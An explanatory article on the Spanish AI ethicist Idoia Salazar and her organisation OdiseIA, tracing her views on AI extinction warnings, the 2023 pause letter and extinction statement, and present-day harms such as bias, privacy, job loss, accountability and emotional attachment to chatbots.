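# Idoia Salazar on AI risk: extinction fears and present-day harms

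## Who Idoia Salazar is and what the argument over AI extinction is about

Idoia Salazar is a Spanish journalist, author and university teacher who presides over OdiseIA, the Spanish Observatory of the Social and Ethical Impact of Artificial Intelligence. In the autumn of 2026, Spanish news outlets asked her whether AI could end humanity. By then, the heads of the largest AI companies were themselves warning that it could.

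Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Present-day harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy, disinformation and lost jobs. Many people worry about both but disagree over which should come first in law and public attention, and over whether discussing one draws attention away from the other.

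Salazar came to AI from journalism. The European Science-Media Hub's *Idoia Ana Salazar García*, a profile on a European Parliament site for journalists, lists a doctorate in journalism and a post as head of research and development at Prisa Digital, the online arm of the group that publishes *El País*. She teaches at CEU San Pablo University, a private university in Madrid, which lists her in its faculty of arts and communication. She also leads a research group on the social impact of AI and robotics. The first of her four books is a guide to the parts of the internet that search engines miss. The latest, according to the list accompanying LAPIPA_Studios' podcast interview *Idoia Salazar · President & Founder at OdiseIA* (2022), is *The Algorithm and I*, a guide to living alongside artificial beings. She wrote another, *The Myth of the Algorithm*, with Richard Benjamins of the telecoms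 company Telefónica, according to Global CIO Forum's *Dr. Idoia Salazar*.

Her biographies describe her link to the European Parliament in different ways. LAPIPA_Studios lists her among the experts who assist the Parliament's AI observatory. madri+d's *Idoia Salazar García*, a profile from a Madrid science network, calls her a member of the observatory's "team of experts". The first description is safer to rely on because it is the weaker claim.

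She has also worked on AI regulation. According to the World Economic Forum's profile, *Idoia Ana Salazar Garcia*, she worked with the Spanish government on a regulatory sandbox (a supervised setting in which companies try out AI systems against the rules), a national AI seal, and AESIA, the agency that supervises algorithms. The same profile names her as co-founder and joint chief executive of Raight.ai, which works on responsible AI projects internationally. She also directs a chair in generative AI at her university. According to DES, a technology congress where she has spoken, the European Union's Next Generation recovery funds pay for the chair.

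### OdiseIA and its partners

OdiseIA opened on 17 September 2019 at the Google Campus. Fundación Pablo VI, a Madrid foundation, described it as an independent non-profit association that would watch over the good use of AI. The foundation's director general, Jesús Avezuela, sat on OdiseIA's first board with Salazar, Benjamins, the journalist Mar Cabra, the air force colonel and cybersecurity specialist Ángel Gómez de Ágreda, the computer scientist Asunción Gómez and Mónica Villas, an engineer who had worked at IBM. Two senior government officials came to the launch. Many profiles describe Salazar simply as the founder, but Fundación Pablo VI calls her president and co-founder, which fits the number of people involved at the start.

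OdiseIA was set up partly because the public feared AI. In its account of the launch, the foundation attributed that fear partly to novels, films, poor information and the confusion of AI with robots. It also saw a real basis for the fear, because machines had begun to make decisions once reserved for people. OdiseIA would give guidance on good use of AI and study the possible consequences of bad use.

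OdiseIA advises companies and public bodies, runs courses and events, publishes guides and does research. When OdiseIA signed a cooperation agreement with CEU San Pablo University, Fundación Pablo VI reported that it had more than 150 associated experts and three institutional partners, which were the consultancy PwC, the lawyers' mutual insurer Mutualidad de la Abogacía, and the registrars' professional body, the Colegio de Registradores. Other partners joined for individual projects. In November 2020 OdiseIA started GuIA, an initiative to turn ethical principles into concrete measures, at an event with IBM, Google, Microsoft, Telefónica and the Spanish Secretary of State for Digitalisation and AI (Panorama Audiovisual, 2020). Tecnalia's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in companies* (2023) announced that OdiseIA had joined forces with a research centre in July 2023 to work on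 responsible AI in companies. Spain's official gazette, BOE (2024), lists OdiseIA's president among the signatories of an agreement of 21 May 2024 with Red.es, a state-owned digital agency, along with several universities and the foundations of Telefónica, the bank la Caixa and the broadcaster Atresmedia. The signature proves a formal tie to the state, but doesn't by itself prove that OdiseIA received a grant.

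OdiseIA, Salazar's organisation, first used the name OdiseIA4Good for a hackathon in February 2025. The three-day contest to build AI tools for vulnerable people had support from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, and the King of Spain as honorary president, according to Fundación Pablo VI. The foundation hosted a second hackathon from 23 to 25 February 2026. OdiseIA also tried to crowdfund an OdiseIA4Good Foundation on Goteo. The campaign offered tiers from €10 for individuals to €5,000 for companies, which would get their logo on the new foundation's website. It closed on 31 March 2026, having raised €172 from four backers against a minimum of €33,000.

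The name OdiseIA4Good stayed in use after the appeal failed. In a press release dated 5 October, OdiseIA (2026) calls OdiseIA4Good the "evolution" of OdiseIA, gives Salazar's title as president and CEO, and says UNESCO recognises the organisation. It also still uses the older name, presenting OdiseIA and OdiseIA4Good as joint promoters of a new campaign, OdiseIA4Human. The campaign includes a competition tied to a CEU San Pablo chair in generative AI with the consultancy Deloitte.

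In AI research, alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. In the release, OdiseIA also asks for "human–human alignment" first, meaning that people should agree on the values, limits and future they want before they ask a machine to follow them.

### The two texts of 2023

The present argument about extinction took shape in the spring of 2023, around two short documents that newspapers often ran together.

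The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, issued the first, the pause letter, on 22 March 2023. The letter called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The laboratories would use the time to agree on shared safety rules. Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed it. The letter cited the risk of losing control of civilisation, but also propaganda and the automation of jobs, which are close to what Salazar's side of the debate would call present-day harms.

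The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. The statement is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It does not call for a pause, propose a law or set a deadline. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it and went on building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

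A person can therefore agree with one text and not the other. Somebody who finds extinction far-fetched could still want a six-month pause to deal with disinformation, while a pause could seem useless or unenforceable to somebody who takes extinction seriously. Agreeing or disagreeing with "the letters" in general therefore settles very little, and the same is true of any reply to them, including Salazar's.

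### What Spanish newspapers made of it

*Artificial intelligence in the public debate* (García-Orosa, González-Arias et al., 2026), a study in a journal of the Complutense University of Madrid, examines how the debate reached Spanish readers. It draws on 2,705 articles that six newspapers published between December 2022 and November 2023, the first year after the launch of ChatGPT. The researchers chose *El País*, *El Mundo*, *20 Minutos*, *El Confidencial*, *ElDiario.es* and *Infolibre* to cover a range of political lines and both old and new media, but *20 Minutos* and *El Confidencial* supplied two thirds of the articles. Coverage grew from 98 articles in the first month to 411 in the last.

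The researchers searched these articles for the word *riesgo* (risk) and discarded passages unrelated to AI, such as those on "venture capital" (*capital de riesgo*). They kept the statements that specified who or what was in danger and grouped them accordingly.

| What is at risk | Statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation and humanity | 152 | 27.7% |
| Individuals | 145 | 26.5% |
| The economy | 98 | 17.9% |
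| Social groups | 57 | 10.4% |
| Institutions | 47 | 8.6% |
| Technological systems and critical infrastructure | 44 | 8.0% |
| The environment | 5 | 0.9% |

The rows add up to 548, though the paper also gives the total as 547. The breakdown by newspaper has a more serious error. It lists 111 passages in *El Confidencial* that contain the word "risk", but then lists 282 such passages about AI. This makes the comparison between newspapers unusable, though the totals can still be used.

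Humanity is the largest category, a result the study emphasizes. The category covers autonomous weapons, espionage and disinformation campaigns as well as runaway superintelligence, so at most 27.7% of the statements are about extinction. Individuals, the economy, social groups and institutions together account for 347 statements, more than twice as many as humanity does. These categories include job losses, surveillance and algorithmic bias, which is systematic unfairness to some group in an automated system's output. The search also missed articles that spoke of a "danger" or a "threat" without using the word "risk".

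Alarm did come in bursts. Statements about civilisation and humanity reached 25 in April, 31 in May and 42 in November, the month of the British government's AI Safety Summit. García-Orosa and colleagues link the May figure to the extinction statement, but this seems unlikely because the statement appeared on the 30th. Something earlier in the month must explain most of that figure. One possible cause is that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google at the start of May and begun to warn about the technology. Worries about individuals and the economy were steadier throughout the year.

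Journalists and media outlets were the most frequent voices on AI risk, with 28.6% of the total, followed by governments and regulators (25.6%), business (21.5%) and academics (15.9%). Non-governmental organisations came last with 3.8%. Salazar, a professor who heads a non-profit, could fall under either academics or non-governmental organisations.

The study relies on quotations, not counts, to examine who talked up the danger and why. It finds a suspicion in the press that technology companies gain from apocalyptic talk. In June 2023 *El País* suggested that companies like OpenAI would rather have politicians debate a distant catastrophe than pass laws that hold back business now. *20 Minutos* asked whether Musk had signed the pause letter to gain time for his own AI company. The philosopher Émile Torres complained that so much attention to AI gives the companies behind it "a kind of free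 pass". Torres's complaint is about accountability, meaning that an identifiable person or organisation has to answer for what an AI system does. Even Max Tegmark, who heads the institute behind the pause letter, thought that companies benefit when people worried about fairness and people worried about extinction fight each other.

Several people played down the danger. Óscar Cordón, a professor of AI at the University of Granada, compared worry about superintelligence to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Bill Gates called the risks real but manageable. Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, spoke of a "great hype cycle" and cited past panics over radio and the bicycle. The investor Marc Andreessen likened believers in AI risk to an apocalyptic cult.

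Clegg and Andreessen also had money at stake, which weakens the idea that commercial interest pushes only towards alarm. García-Orosa and colleagues base their case that companies have a hidden motive on what columnists and critics supposed, not on any company document. They write cautiously that some companies "could be" promoting long-term risks for their own ends. That may well be true of some companies, but it wouldn't settle whether the risk is real.

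### September 2026

In September 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk, who also head AI laboratories, backed the call, as Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026). In 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed only a sentence that did not commit them to any specific action.

By mid-September the story was everywhere in Spain. Radiocable's *Claves y recomendaciones para sobrevivir en el debate apocalíptico sobre la IA* (2026), the page for a radio programme of 14 September, opens by asking whether AI will finish off the human species and insists that this is no longer science fiction. A psychologist on the programme talked about anxiety and advised people to live by what is probable rather than what is merely possible. The programme also told listeners that Anthropic and three other industry giants now saw a real risk and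 wanted to pause development. "Pause" was too strong a word, at least for Amodei, who opposed a general pause in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) and argued for outside testing and a wait between model generations.

Other Spanish-language outlets were more skeptical. TEKIOS's *Anthropic, OpenAI y Google estudian crear un organismo de seguridad* (2026), citing an American newspaper, reported that the three companies were considering a joint safety body, and remarked that they now wanted to slow a technology they had sped up themselves. The next day, the left-wing newspaper El Salto went further. The headline of its article *Los tecnoligarcas desatan el pánico al apocalipsis IA* (2026) accuses "tech oligarchs" of unleashing panic, and the summary contrasts their talk of annihilation with a United Nations request that states regulate AI to protect human rights. *El País* had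 voiced the same suspicion in 2023, but now it was directed at companies that were asking to be slowed down.

Salazar's answer, published on 20 September, was that humanity will disappear if it fails to make use of AI. Casado (2026) used it as the headline of *Idoia Salazar (OdiseIA): La humanidad desaparecerá, pero si no aprovecha la IA*. Two weeks later OdiseIA launched its new campaign, whose stated aim is to move from seeing AI as a threat to seeing it as an ally.

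## What Salazar says about extinction and about slowing AI down

Salazar was responding to apocalyptic talk about AI well before the two texts of 2023. Her first long response is an essay on an ethics for robots, published by Fundación Pablo VI, which she signed as founder and board member of OdiseIA. The essay is undated, but she announces OdiseIA's creation in it, so she probably wrote it around the observatory's launch in September 2019.

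### An ethics for robots

Salazar asks why AI unsettles people more than the internet or the steam engine did. She concedes that the steam engine also met resistance. The Luddites, English artisans of the nineteenth century, protested against machines that destroyed jobs or made them impersonal, but in her account the machines' advantages won out. She sees a peaceful "neo-Luddism" today among people who think new technology clearly harms society. She grants that AI gives them more grounds for this view, because the new machines seem to have qualities that people had thought were uniquely human. This raises the question of what is left for humans if a machine can decide intelligently.

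Salazar first replies that humans supply the context. People call a decision intelligent when whoever made it considered the circumstances, including ethics, as well as the data. An algorithm may draw better-founded conclusions than a person from the data it has, but she says that "at least for the moment" it can't provide the ethics that would make its decision acceptable to society. Her case doesn't depend on that limit, which she accepts may not last. She then asks whether people are worrying about the right thing.

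Salazar thinks the right question is what people should let machines do, regardless of what machines become able to do. For the loss of human control, this means asking whether people should let algorithms make autonomous decisions on matters that are important to people. She writes that AI has not come to replace humanity as the "superior species", and she compares it to the printing press and the washing machine. In her view, humans still make the final decision and need not give that up unless they want to. Whether the future turns out "apocalyptic or integrating" depends, she argues, on what people decide now.

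This position is easier to defend than the claim that machines will never be dangerous, because Salazar doesn't rule out a bad future and far more capable AI would not prove her wrong. But her argument assumes that people will keep the power to say no, which those who warn of catastrophe doubt.

Salazar also thought that people's prejudices would fade if they saw others using AI responsibly and to good effect. But if public discussion kept dwelling on replacement and the superiority of machines, people would receive AI less warmly, and society would be much slower to benefit. She therefore wanted OdiseIA to teach the public enough to drop its prejudices and concentrate on the technology's real advantages and drawbacks. Since she includes the drawbacks, it would be unfair to read this as plain promotion. Still, her view is in some tension with asking "should we?", because the answer may be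 "not yet", and in the essay she counts delay only as a loss.

Near the end she suggests taking AI by the hand and teaching it our ethics, if we can boast of having any. She says it lightly. Seven years later, OdiseIA built a campaign on a similar idea.

Salazar uses the word "apocalyptic" again in connection with her book on the robot revolution. According to *La revolución de los robots*, Fundación Pablo VI's undated notice of the book, she argues for a "less apocalyptic and more conciliatory" scenario and says it is up to us whether it comes about. The foundation's account of her career doesn't mention OdiseIA, which suggests that the notice is the older text. Her next sentences are about which tasks machines will take over and about complex decisions, in health or law for example, which she thinks people and machines should share, so she was not talking about extinction. The foundation,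 in its own words rather than hers, also calls the public's fears about privacy, isolation and lost jobs understandable but often based more on prejudice than on facts. Her early remarks about apocalypse are therefore weak evidence of what she thought about human extinction.

### The silence of 2023

Salazar is not known to have responded publicly in 2023 to either the pause letter or the extinction statement, or to have signed either one. The pause letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, so the lack of a newspaper story about her signing it would be only weak evidence that she didn't.

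On 4 April 2023, about two weeks after the pause letter, *El Mundo* ran a long piece with a headline saying that slowing development is not the solution. Terrasa (2023), in *Cómo regular el auge de la IA*, attributes the line to José Ignacio Latorre, who wrote a book on ethics for machines. Latorre shared the worry about a huge technical advance reaching an unprepared society, but he wanted lawmaking to speed up rather than science to stop. Salazar, the president of OdiseIA, might have said something similar, but the article neither quotes nor mentions her.

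Her concern with present-day harms doesn't indicate her view of the letter either, because people who shared that concern disagreed about it. Ulises Cortés, who leads an AI research group at Barcelona's supercomputing centre, feared that widespread false information would do enormous damage to democracy, and he signed. The Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh also wanted attention on current risks, including false information and manipulative chatbots, but he rejected the letter. He told Terrasa that it exaggerated, that people would find ways around a moratorium, and that the loss of control to worry about was the concentration of AI in a few large companies. He asked for regulation and independent audits.

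Salazar's co-founder and co-author Richard Benjamins did respond to both texts. His article is in *Inteligencia artificial* (2023), an issue of the Spanish periodical Bifurcaciones that appeared after the extinction statement. He acknowledged that nobody could say with scientific certainty whether an enormous disaster was coming. But he thought people raising the alarm credited language models with intentions, common sense and reasoning that the models lacked, since they worked by predicting the next words. He was judging the models of 2023, and he labelled part of this judgement as opinion. He argued that the consequences of AI depend on the people and organisations that apply it. He called it important and positive that more organisations were thinking about AI's possible harms, and concluded that society should not turn to science-fiction films and stop everything.

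Benjamins wrote under his own name, so his answer does not necessarily represent OdiseIA's view or Salazar's, though his stress on human responsibility is close to hers in the robot essay. Salazar's article in the same issue was instead about whether a robot could be capable of love.

### What she told TELOS

In November 2023, Sales (2023) asked six Spanish specialists, including Salazar, three questions for *Desafíos y oportunidades de la IA* in Fundación Telefónica's magazine *TELOS*. The questions covered the state of AI and its near future, its ethical challenges, and privacy. Salazar did not mention extinction, the pause letter or the extinction statement, but the omission means little because Sales had not asked about them.

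Two of the other specialists played down the prospect of machines that match human intelligence when they answered the first question. Ramón López de Mántaras, a pioneer of AI in Spain, saw no progress anywhere towards a general AI that truly understands the world. Jordi Torres of the Polytechnic University of Catalonia said that such machines would require breakthroughs that might never come. Salazar, by contrast, told Sales that AI was already advancing exponentially and would do so even more in future.

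She also said that more and more companies were committing to AI because not using it "is not an option". She was talking about business competition, but she and OdiseIA later said something similar about humanity as a whole.

Salazar wanted people to put much more effort into competent regulation as AI evolved, to prevent its dangers. She expected generative AI, which produces text and images, to bring a social revolution that people would have to learn to cope with for its effects to be good. She listed human oversight among the main ethical challenges, along with discrimination, privacy, security and decisions that nobody can explain. She said people need technical safeguards and human supervision because AI can act autonomously and they always tend to trust it too much. This applied above all where a system's action could affect fundamental rights.

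In that interview, Salazar came closest to addressing the pace of AI development in her remark about regulation. She described rules and technology advancing together, whereas the pause letter put safety rules first. She didn't offer this as a reply to the letter, and someone could hold her view and still have welcomed a six-month pause.

In the robot essay, Salazar expected the engineer or the engineer's team to do the supervising by checking the data for bias. By the 2023 interview, she was also counting on legislation and on companies willing to adopt ethical standards close to those the coming European AI law would require.

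### "Humanity will disappear"

On 20 September 2026, the day Salazar's best-known statement on extinction appeared, the Spanish news agency EFE asked four AI scientists whether there was a real risk of AI extinguishing humanity and, if so, what to do about it. The headline of Mayo (2026), *La inteligencia artificial "se nos va de las manos"*, uses a Spanish expression for losing control that literally means "is slipping out of our hands", whereas Salazar had been writing since about 2019 that the outcome was in our hands.

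Her own interview, with its headline about humanity disappearing if it does not make use of AI, came out the same day. The *pero* ("but") in the Spanish wording reverses the alarmist's claim. The verb *aprovechar* means to make good use of something or benefit from it, which is narrower than using it. Casado gives her reason, which is that the world can't face global problems such as climate change or health crises without the best technologies.

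Laid out step by step, the argument looks like this:

1. Humanity faces global problems, such as climate change and health crises, that could destroy it if it fails to deal with them.
2. It cannot deal with them without the best technologies.
3. AI is one of those technologies.
4. Therefore humanity will disappear if it does not make use of AI.

Casado attributes the second step and the conclusion to Salazar. The first and third steps are a reconstruction, included because the argument doesn't hold together without them. To conclude that giving up AI is more dangerous than continuing with it, she would also need the premise that the danger from AI itself is smaller or easier to control. The robot essay may supply this premise, since she wrote there that people keep the final decision as long as they want it. Adding it makes her case as strong as it can be, but combines statements made about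 seven years apart.

Much of Salazar's argument holds even if climate change or a pandemic would not kill everyone. Without advanced AI, many people could still die whom better medicines or forecasts would have saved, and anyone who proposed going without it would have to take those deaths into account. The signatories of the extinction statement had listed AI beside pandemics as a threat of the same order, whereas Salazar counts it among the defences against pandemics.

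Salazar's argument counts less clearly against slowing AI down than against giving it up. The slowdown that Amodei called for that September would leave existing AI in use, so her argument counts against it only if solving the problems she has in mind requires future models soon. Her phrase "the best technologies" may suggest that it does. She was answering the question about extinction, and her answer gives no opinion on Amodei's call.

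In the robot essay, Salazar said that fearing AI would delay its benefits. The later claim attributed to her, that not using AI would lead to the end of humanity, is much stronger. Some of the difference may come from the headline, which gives her claim without quotation marks and may have shortened a more careful sentence. Still, in both cases she argues from what people lose by holding back.

### From alarm to action

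Two weeks later, on 5 October 2026, Salazar's organisation, OdiseIA, launched OdiseIA4Human, which it describes as an international movement. In the press release, OdiseIA says that using AI is no longer optional, because it is already part of how people live, work, learn and relate to one another, and that the remaining question is how people want to live with it. It thinks it is time to go "from alarm to action", with "less paralysing fear and more shared responsibility".

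The campaign's new idea is human–human alignment, which holds that people should agree on values and limits before they ask AI to follow them. OdiseIA thinks humans and AI can form a real alliance only after that, with ethics, responsibility and human oversight part of the design from the start.

There is a good argument for this order of work, though the release doesn't state it explicitly. Technical alignment doesn't determine which people a system should obey. An engineer could solve the technical problem completely and still build a machine that served one company or government against everybody else. Someone has to decide whose intentions count, and no laboratory can do that by improving its training methods. The same argument is compatible with caution about pace, since the limits people agree on could include one on how fast the most capable systems advance. OdiseIA neither proposes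 such a limit nor rules one out, and the release contains nothing about extinction or the slowdown that the heads of the AI companies had just called for.

The campaign has four lines of work:

- **Report:** a study of trends and scenarios for AI's effect on work between 2027 and 2030, with a look ahead to 2035.
- **Challenge:** a competition to imagine new professions that combine human abilities with AI, which absorbs the existing GENIA prizes.
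- **Summit:** an international meeting on 23 February 2027, with research, practical experience and the competition's finalists.
- **Community:** an international network open to anyone who wants to contribute to responsible AI.

Most of this is about jobs. The report and the competition deal with the future of work, the finalists' ideas will go to the summit, and the campaign's closing slogan is a promise to build "the future of work". OdiseIA calls an agreement on values and limits essential, yet none of the four is a procedure for reaching one. The summit and the community might become places to seek that agreement, but the organisation doesn't say who would take part, how they would settle their differences or what would bind an AI company to the result.

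In the release, Salazar says, "For years we have talked, rightly, about the risks of artificial intelligence." She adds that society now has to go further, agree on the future it wants and work to make AI an ally. By saying "rightly" (*con razón*), she distances herself from people who dismiss the whole discussion as hype. She doesn't say which risks she means, so the statement can't be read as endorsing the extinction warnings. In the robot essay she spoke mainly of prejudices that education would dissolve, whereas in 2026 she presents the talk of risk as justified but insufficient.

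Salazar has also widened her view of who is responsible, from engineers to companies and lawmakers, and then to society as a whole. She still believes that human decisions, not the technology, will determine the outcome. She also still takes the use of AI as a given and focuses her demands on how it is used.

Her most recent interview, which EFE's site on women's issues published on 4 December 2026, has a headline about a much more intimate danger: no AI loves you, it only calculates you. In *Idoia Salazar, directora del Observatorio de la IA* (Baena, 2026), she warns that models can simulate empathy and affection, and that people should not mistake their answers for emotions.

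## The harms Salazar puts first

Salazar gives her fullest account of what can go wrong with AI in a paper she wrote with Benjamins, the Telefónica executive who co-founded OdiseIA. For *Towards a framework for understanding societal and ethical implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Benjamins and Salazar García (2020) searched white papers, magazine reports and scientific articles for the most common worries and sorted them into seven groups. They consulted their online sources between May and October 2018, so much of the work predates both OdiseIA and ChatGPT.

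| Group | What it covers | What they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended side effects | Bias, decisions nobody can explain, loss of privacy | Tools that check data for bias, research on explainable algorithms, privacy by design |
| Liability | Accidents with self-learning machines such as driverless cars | Government discussion of who is liable |
| Unknown consequences | Unemployment, falling tax income, pensions | Retraining, changes to schooling, study of a universal basic income |
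| Relations between people and robots | Robot carers, a robot as boss, marriage to a robot | Study of the possible relationships |
| Concentration of power and wealth | A few very large American and Chinese companies | Study of how to depend on them less |
| Intentional misuse | Cyberattacks, terrorism, fake news | Stronger cybersecurity units |
| Weapons and warfare | Lethal autonomous weapons | Open discussion of how far to go |

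Benjamins and Salazar García don't estimate how likely or serious any of these problems is, so their order is not a ranking. They also mix problems that were already happening when they wrote, such as bias and loss of privacy, with possible future ones, such as mass unemployment.

### Where loss of control falls

Loss of human control has no group of its own. Parts of it appear under liability, because a machine that keeps learning may do things its manufacturer never foresaw, and under autonomous weapons. Benjamins and Salazar García mention the Singularity, which they describe as the point when AI leads to machines smarter than people, only in their conclusion. They call it the probable "final deadline" for solving the seven challenges, such as bias and liability, and add that it may never arrive. They don't discuss what smarter machines might do.

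Two of their proposals would still matter to somebody worried about control. They suggest that safety-critical systems may need formal mathematical checks to ensure that they work correctly in all possible circumstances. They also want international organisations with authority over important AI projects, and compare the monitoring these would do to the way a civil aviation authority handles plane crashes. But learning from accidents works only if people survive to apply the lessons. Their reassurance that humanity has ample experience of recovering from bad decisions has the same limit, because it applies to harms such as a biased lending system, which a bank can correct, but not to extinction.

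Salazar and Benjamins returned to the seven challenges in *El algoritmo y yo* (*The Algorithm and I*), a guide for general readers that Anaya Multimedia published after the European Commission proposed its AI law in 2021. Its closing advice describes a different way people might lose control. Salazar and Benjamins warn that, just as human muscles weakened when machines took over physical work, people's reasoning may weaken if algorithms make too many decisions, until people become "very easy to dominate". They predict "gyms of the mind" as a remedy.

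They don't say who would do the dominating. Still, this is the closest Salazar comes in these works to describing a general loss of human control, and habit alone could cause it, without a hostile machine. In the robot essay, she assumed that people would keep the final decision as long as they wanted it. This weakens that argument, because people who have stopped practising judgement may keep the right to refuse but seldom use it.

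### Bias

The 2020 paper discusses algorithmic bias in the most detail. A bank can delete race and religion from the data it uses for loan decisions, but other details about an applicant may correlate so closely with them that the system discriminates anyway. The data may also come from people unlike those the system will judge. Results from mostly white schools, for instance, are a poor guide to performance at other schools.

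Even with good data, a system can make errors, and engineers can tune it to avoid either false positives (false alarms) or false negatives (missed cases). Their choice affects who gets hurt. In the guide, Salazar and Benjamins give the example of a COVID-19 test. A false alarm confines a household for no reason, while a missed case can lead to many more infections, so the two errors shouldn't count equally. In the paper, they say that such choices in health or justice should be a matter for the field concerned, or even for politics.

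The guide's clearest example of bias comes from mental health. If past treatment records contain far more white patients than black ones, an algorithm could learn from them that white people need psychological help and black people don't. A health service that used the algorithm to choose whom to offer treatment would then discriminate by race, though nobody intended it.

They propose using data that represent the people the system will serve, and checking those data. Salazar repeated this in November 2023, when she told Sales that discrimination can arise if nobody has cleaned and reviewed the data properly. In the paper, she and Benjamins also want governments to publish "bias-free" open data. This is too optimistic, because data that represent one population well may represent another badly. Elsewhere in the paper they ask, more realistically, for data varied enough to minimise unfair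 bias.

In Sales's article, Óscar Corcho, a professor of AI in Madrid, says bias is the main ethical challenge. Salazar first named human oversight as one of the main challenges, then turned to discrimination.

### Privacy

Salazar told Sales that most of the data AI systems use are personal, so they can threaten privacy even when nobody means harm. In the 2020 paper, she and Benjamins cite Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data. They write that the scandal showed the problem was bigger than people might have thought.

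By 2023 she considered much of this legally solved in principle, as long as companies comply with European data protection law, which depends heavily on consent. She made an exception for recommendation engines, which use data that people generate as they use a service. She called using this data without prior consent an intrusion into people's daily lives, and she wanted users to be more aware of it.

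The guide that Anaya Multimedia published helps explain why consent is weaker here. People find it fairly easy to agree to the use of a name and address they typed in themselves, but harder to consent to the use of everything they reveal by watching, clicking and buying. Awareness helps only if they can refuse without losing the service. A technical proposal in the paper would require less of users. Companies could send the algorithm to the data instead of moving the data, which reduces the risk of a breach.

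Salazar doesn't think more privacy is always better. In the guide, she and Benjamins tell patients to guard their data but also to consider letting researchers use it anonymously, because donating data "can save lives". They admit that this may look a little contradictory. Here, as in her later answer on extinction, Salazar considers what people lose by holding back.

### Disinformation

Salazar has said much less about disinformation, which is surprising for a journalist. The 2020 paper mentions fake news only as a form of deliberate misuse and doesn't explain how AI makes it worse.

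In the guide, she and Benjamins describe a different mechanism. They list the viral spread of false news, along with addiction and tunnel vision, among the harmful consequences of companies' own products. On this account, false news can spread widely because of how a platform works, whatever its writer intended. They ask what a company should do when it discovers such a consequence, and say no company has answered explicitly. They point to voluntary ethical codes and the coming European law.

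In 2023 Salazar asked for transparency in generative AI, so that people can tell when a machine has made something. Labels would help with honest publishers, but forgers will leave them off. Transparency therefore doesn't solve the problem raised by López de Mántaras, who answered the same questions for Sales. He expected that a court would one day have to reject a video of a crime because nobody could tell whether it was real.

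### Work

Salazar sounds more hopeful about jobs in her books than in the academic paper. In remarks about her book on robots, quoted by Fundación Pablo VI, she expected machines to take over mechanical jobs and minor decisions. But she also expected handling the machines' data to create many new tasks, as earlier industrial revolutions had created new work.

In the paper, she and Benjamins instead ask whether unemployment might "skyrocket". They add that if fewer people work, the state collects less income tax while spending more on benefits, and pensions become harder to pay. They raise the possibility of a tax on robots and a universal basic income, but recommend neither. They want companies to retrain employees, and governments to adapt education and find out whether the welfare system can last.

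One of the guide's examples comes from journalism. A program at the *Los Angeles Times* publishes earthquake news without human intervention. The Associated Press, an American news agency, automated routine items such as company earnings reports, giving its staff 20% more time for longer and deeper stories. Salazar and Benjamins want AI to complement people in this way. But another employer could use the same saving to cut a fifth of its staff, so the example doesn't show what most workers can expect from automation.

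New jobs can also be bad jobs. López de Mántaras told Sales about people in countries such as the Philippines and Pakistan who spend hours labelling images and cleaning up the output of language models for €0.50 an hour, and sometimes for nothing. Salazar expected this kind of work, handling machines' data, to grow. She could be right about the number of new tasks, and many displaced workers could still end up worse off. OdiseIA's planned report on work may give her a chance to revise her forecast.

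### Accountability

Benjamins and Salazar García say responsibility was easier to assign when users were responsible for misusing a device and manufacturers for its failures. A driverless car that keeps learning may do something that its manufacturer didn't foresee and its owner didn't choose. Benjamins and Salazar García mention the controversial idea of giving such machines legal status, but they take no side and ask governments to discuss liability. That isn't much of a remedy, though they were writing early in the legal debate.

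They are far more definite in the guide, where they write that an algorithm's recommendation is only an option and that the final responsibility will "ALWAYS" be the reader's, "at least for now".

This works for a doctor who can accept or reject a suggested diagnosis, but it works badly for someone whose loan application an algorithm has rejected, because that person never had a recommendation to overrule. It also fits poorly with Salazar's 2023 warning that people always tend to trust AI too much. If users defer to the machine by habit, holding them responsible assigns blame without making the mistake less likely.

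Oversight requires an explanation of an AI system's decisions as well as a person responsible for them. Salazar and Benjamins reject the idea of a "robo-judge" that settles a dispute between a patient and a health insurer without explaining its decision. They tell patients not to be afraid to ask a doctor why a system reached its conclusion. The doctor may not know, since deep-learning systems are hard to explain. Public bodies have a similar problem when they buy AI from a large company that keeps its methods secret. The paper gives the example of police using Amazon's face recognition. A police officer can hardly take responsibility for a match that nobody outside the company can examine.

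### Emotional attachment

Salazar was interested in feelings between people and machines long before she warned about them. In the 2020 paper, she and Benjamins noted that robots in Asia were already keeping lonely old people company, and asked whether people could marry a robot. They wanted governments to study such relationships but did not call them harmful.

In her 2023 essay in Bifurcaciones, Salazar asks whether a robot could be capable of love. Her main example is Akihiko Kondo, a Japanese man who spent more than €17,000 on a wedding to Hatsune Miku, a virtual singer who appears as a hologram in a glass case. The marriage had no official standing, though the company that owns Miku issued a certificate for it. Salazar writes that Miku understands, listens and never disappoints. The developers described it as an escape to a world without pain or disagreement, and she suggests this may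 be what attracted Kondo.

Someone used to a companion who never disagrees may find other people harder to live with, so attachment could plausibly do harm. Salazar doesn't draw this conclusion. She writes that AI has no feelings or emotions "today", though people can increasingly simulate them. She ends by calling for rules of coexistence, new laws and a specific ethics for a society of humans and machines.

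In the interview that Baena published on 4 December 2026, Salazar makes almost the same factual claim. But the headline, "No AI loves you; it only calculates you", omits "today" and is addressed to someone who might believe otherwise. By 2026 she was worried about what people might wrongly think a machine feels, whereas in 2023 she had been curious about what it might come to feel.

A Stanford study of more than 1,100 users of Character.AI, a service for conversations with artificial characters, gives this worry some support. According to El Español's *Los 'chatbots' de IA que prometen combatir la soledad pueden acabar agravándola* (2026), the study found that people with few social ties who sought emotional support there had worse psychological well-being. This doesn't prove that the chatbots made them worse, because unhappy people may be more likely to seek such support. But it does count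 against the prediction Latorre made as a guest contributor to Salazar's guide, that algorithms would make loneliness in old age less hard.

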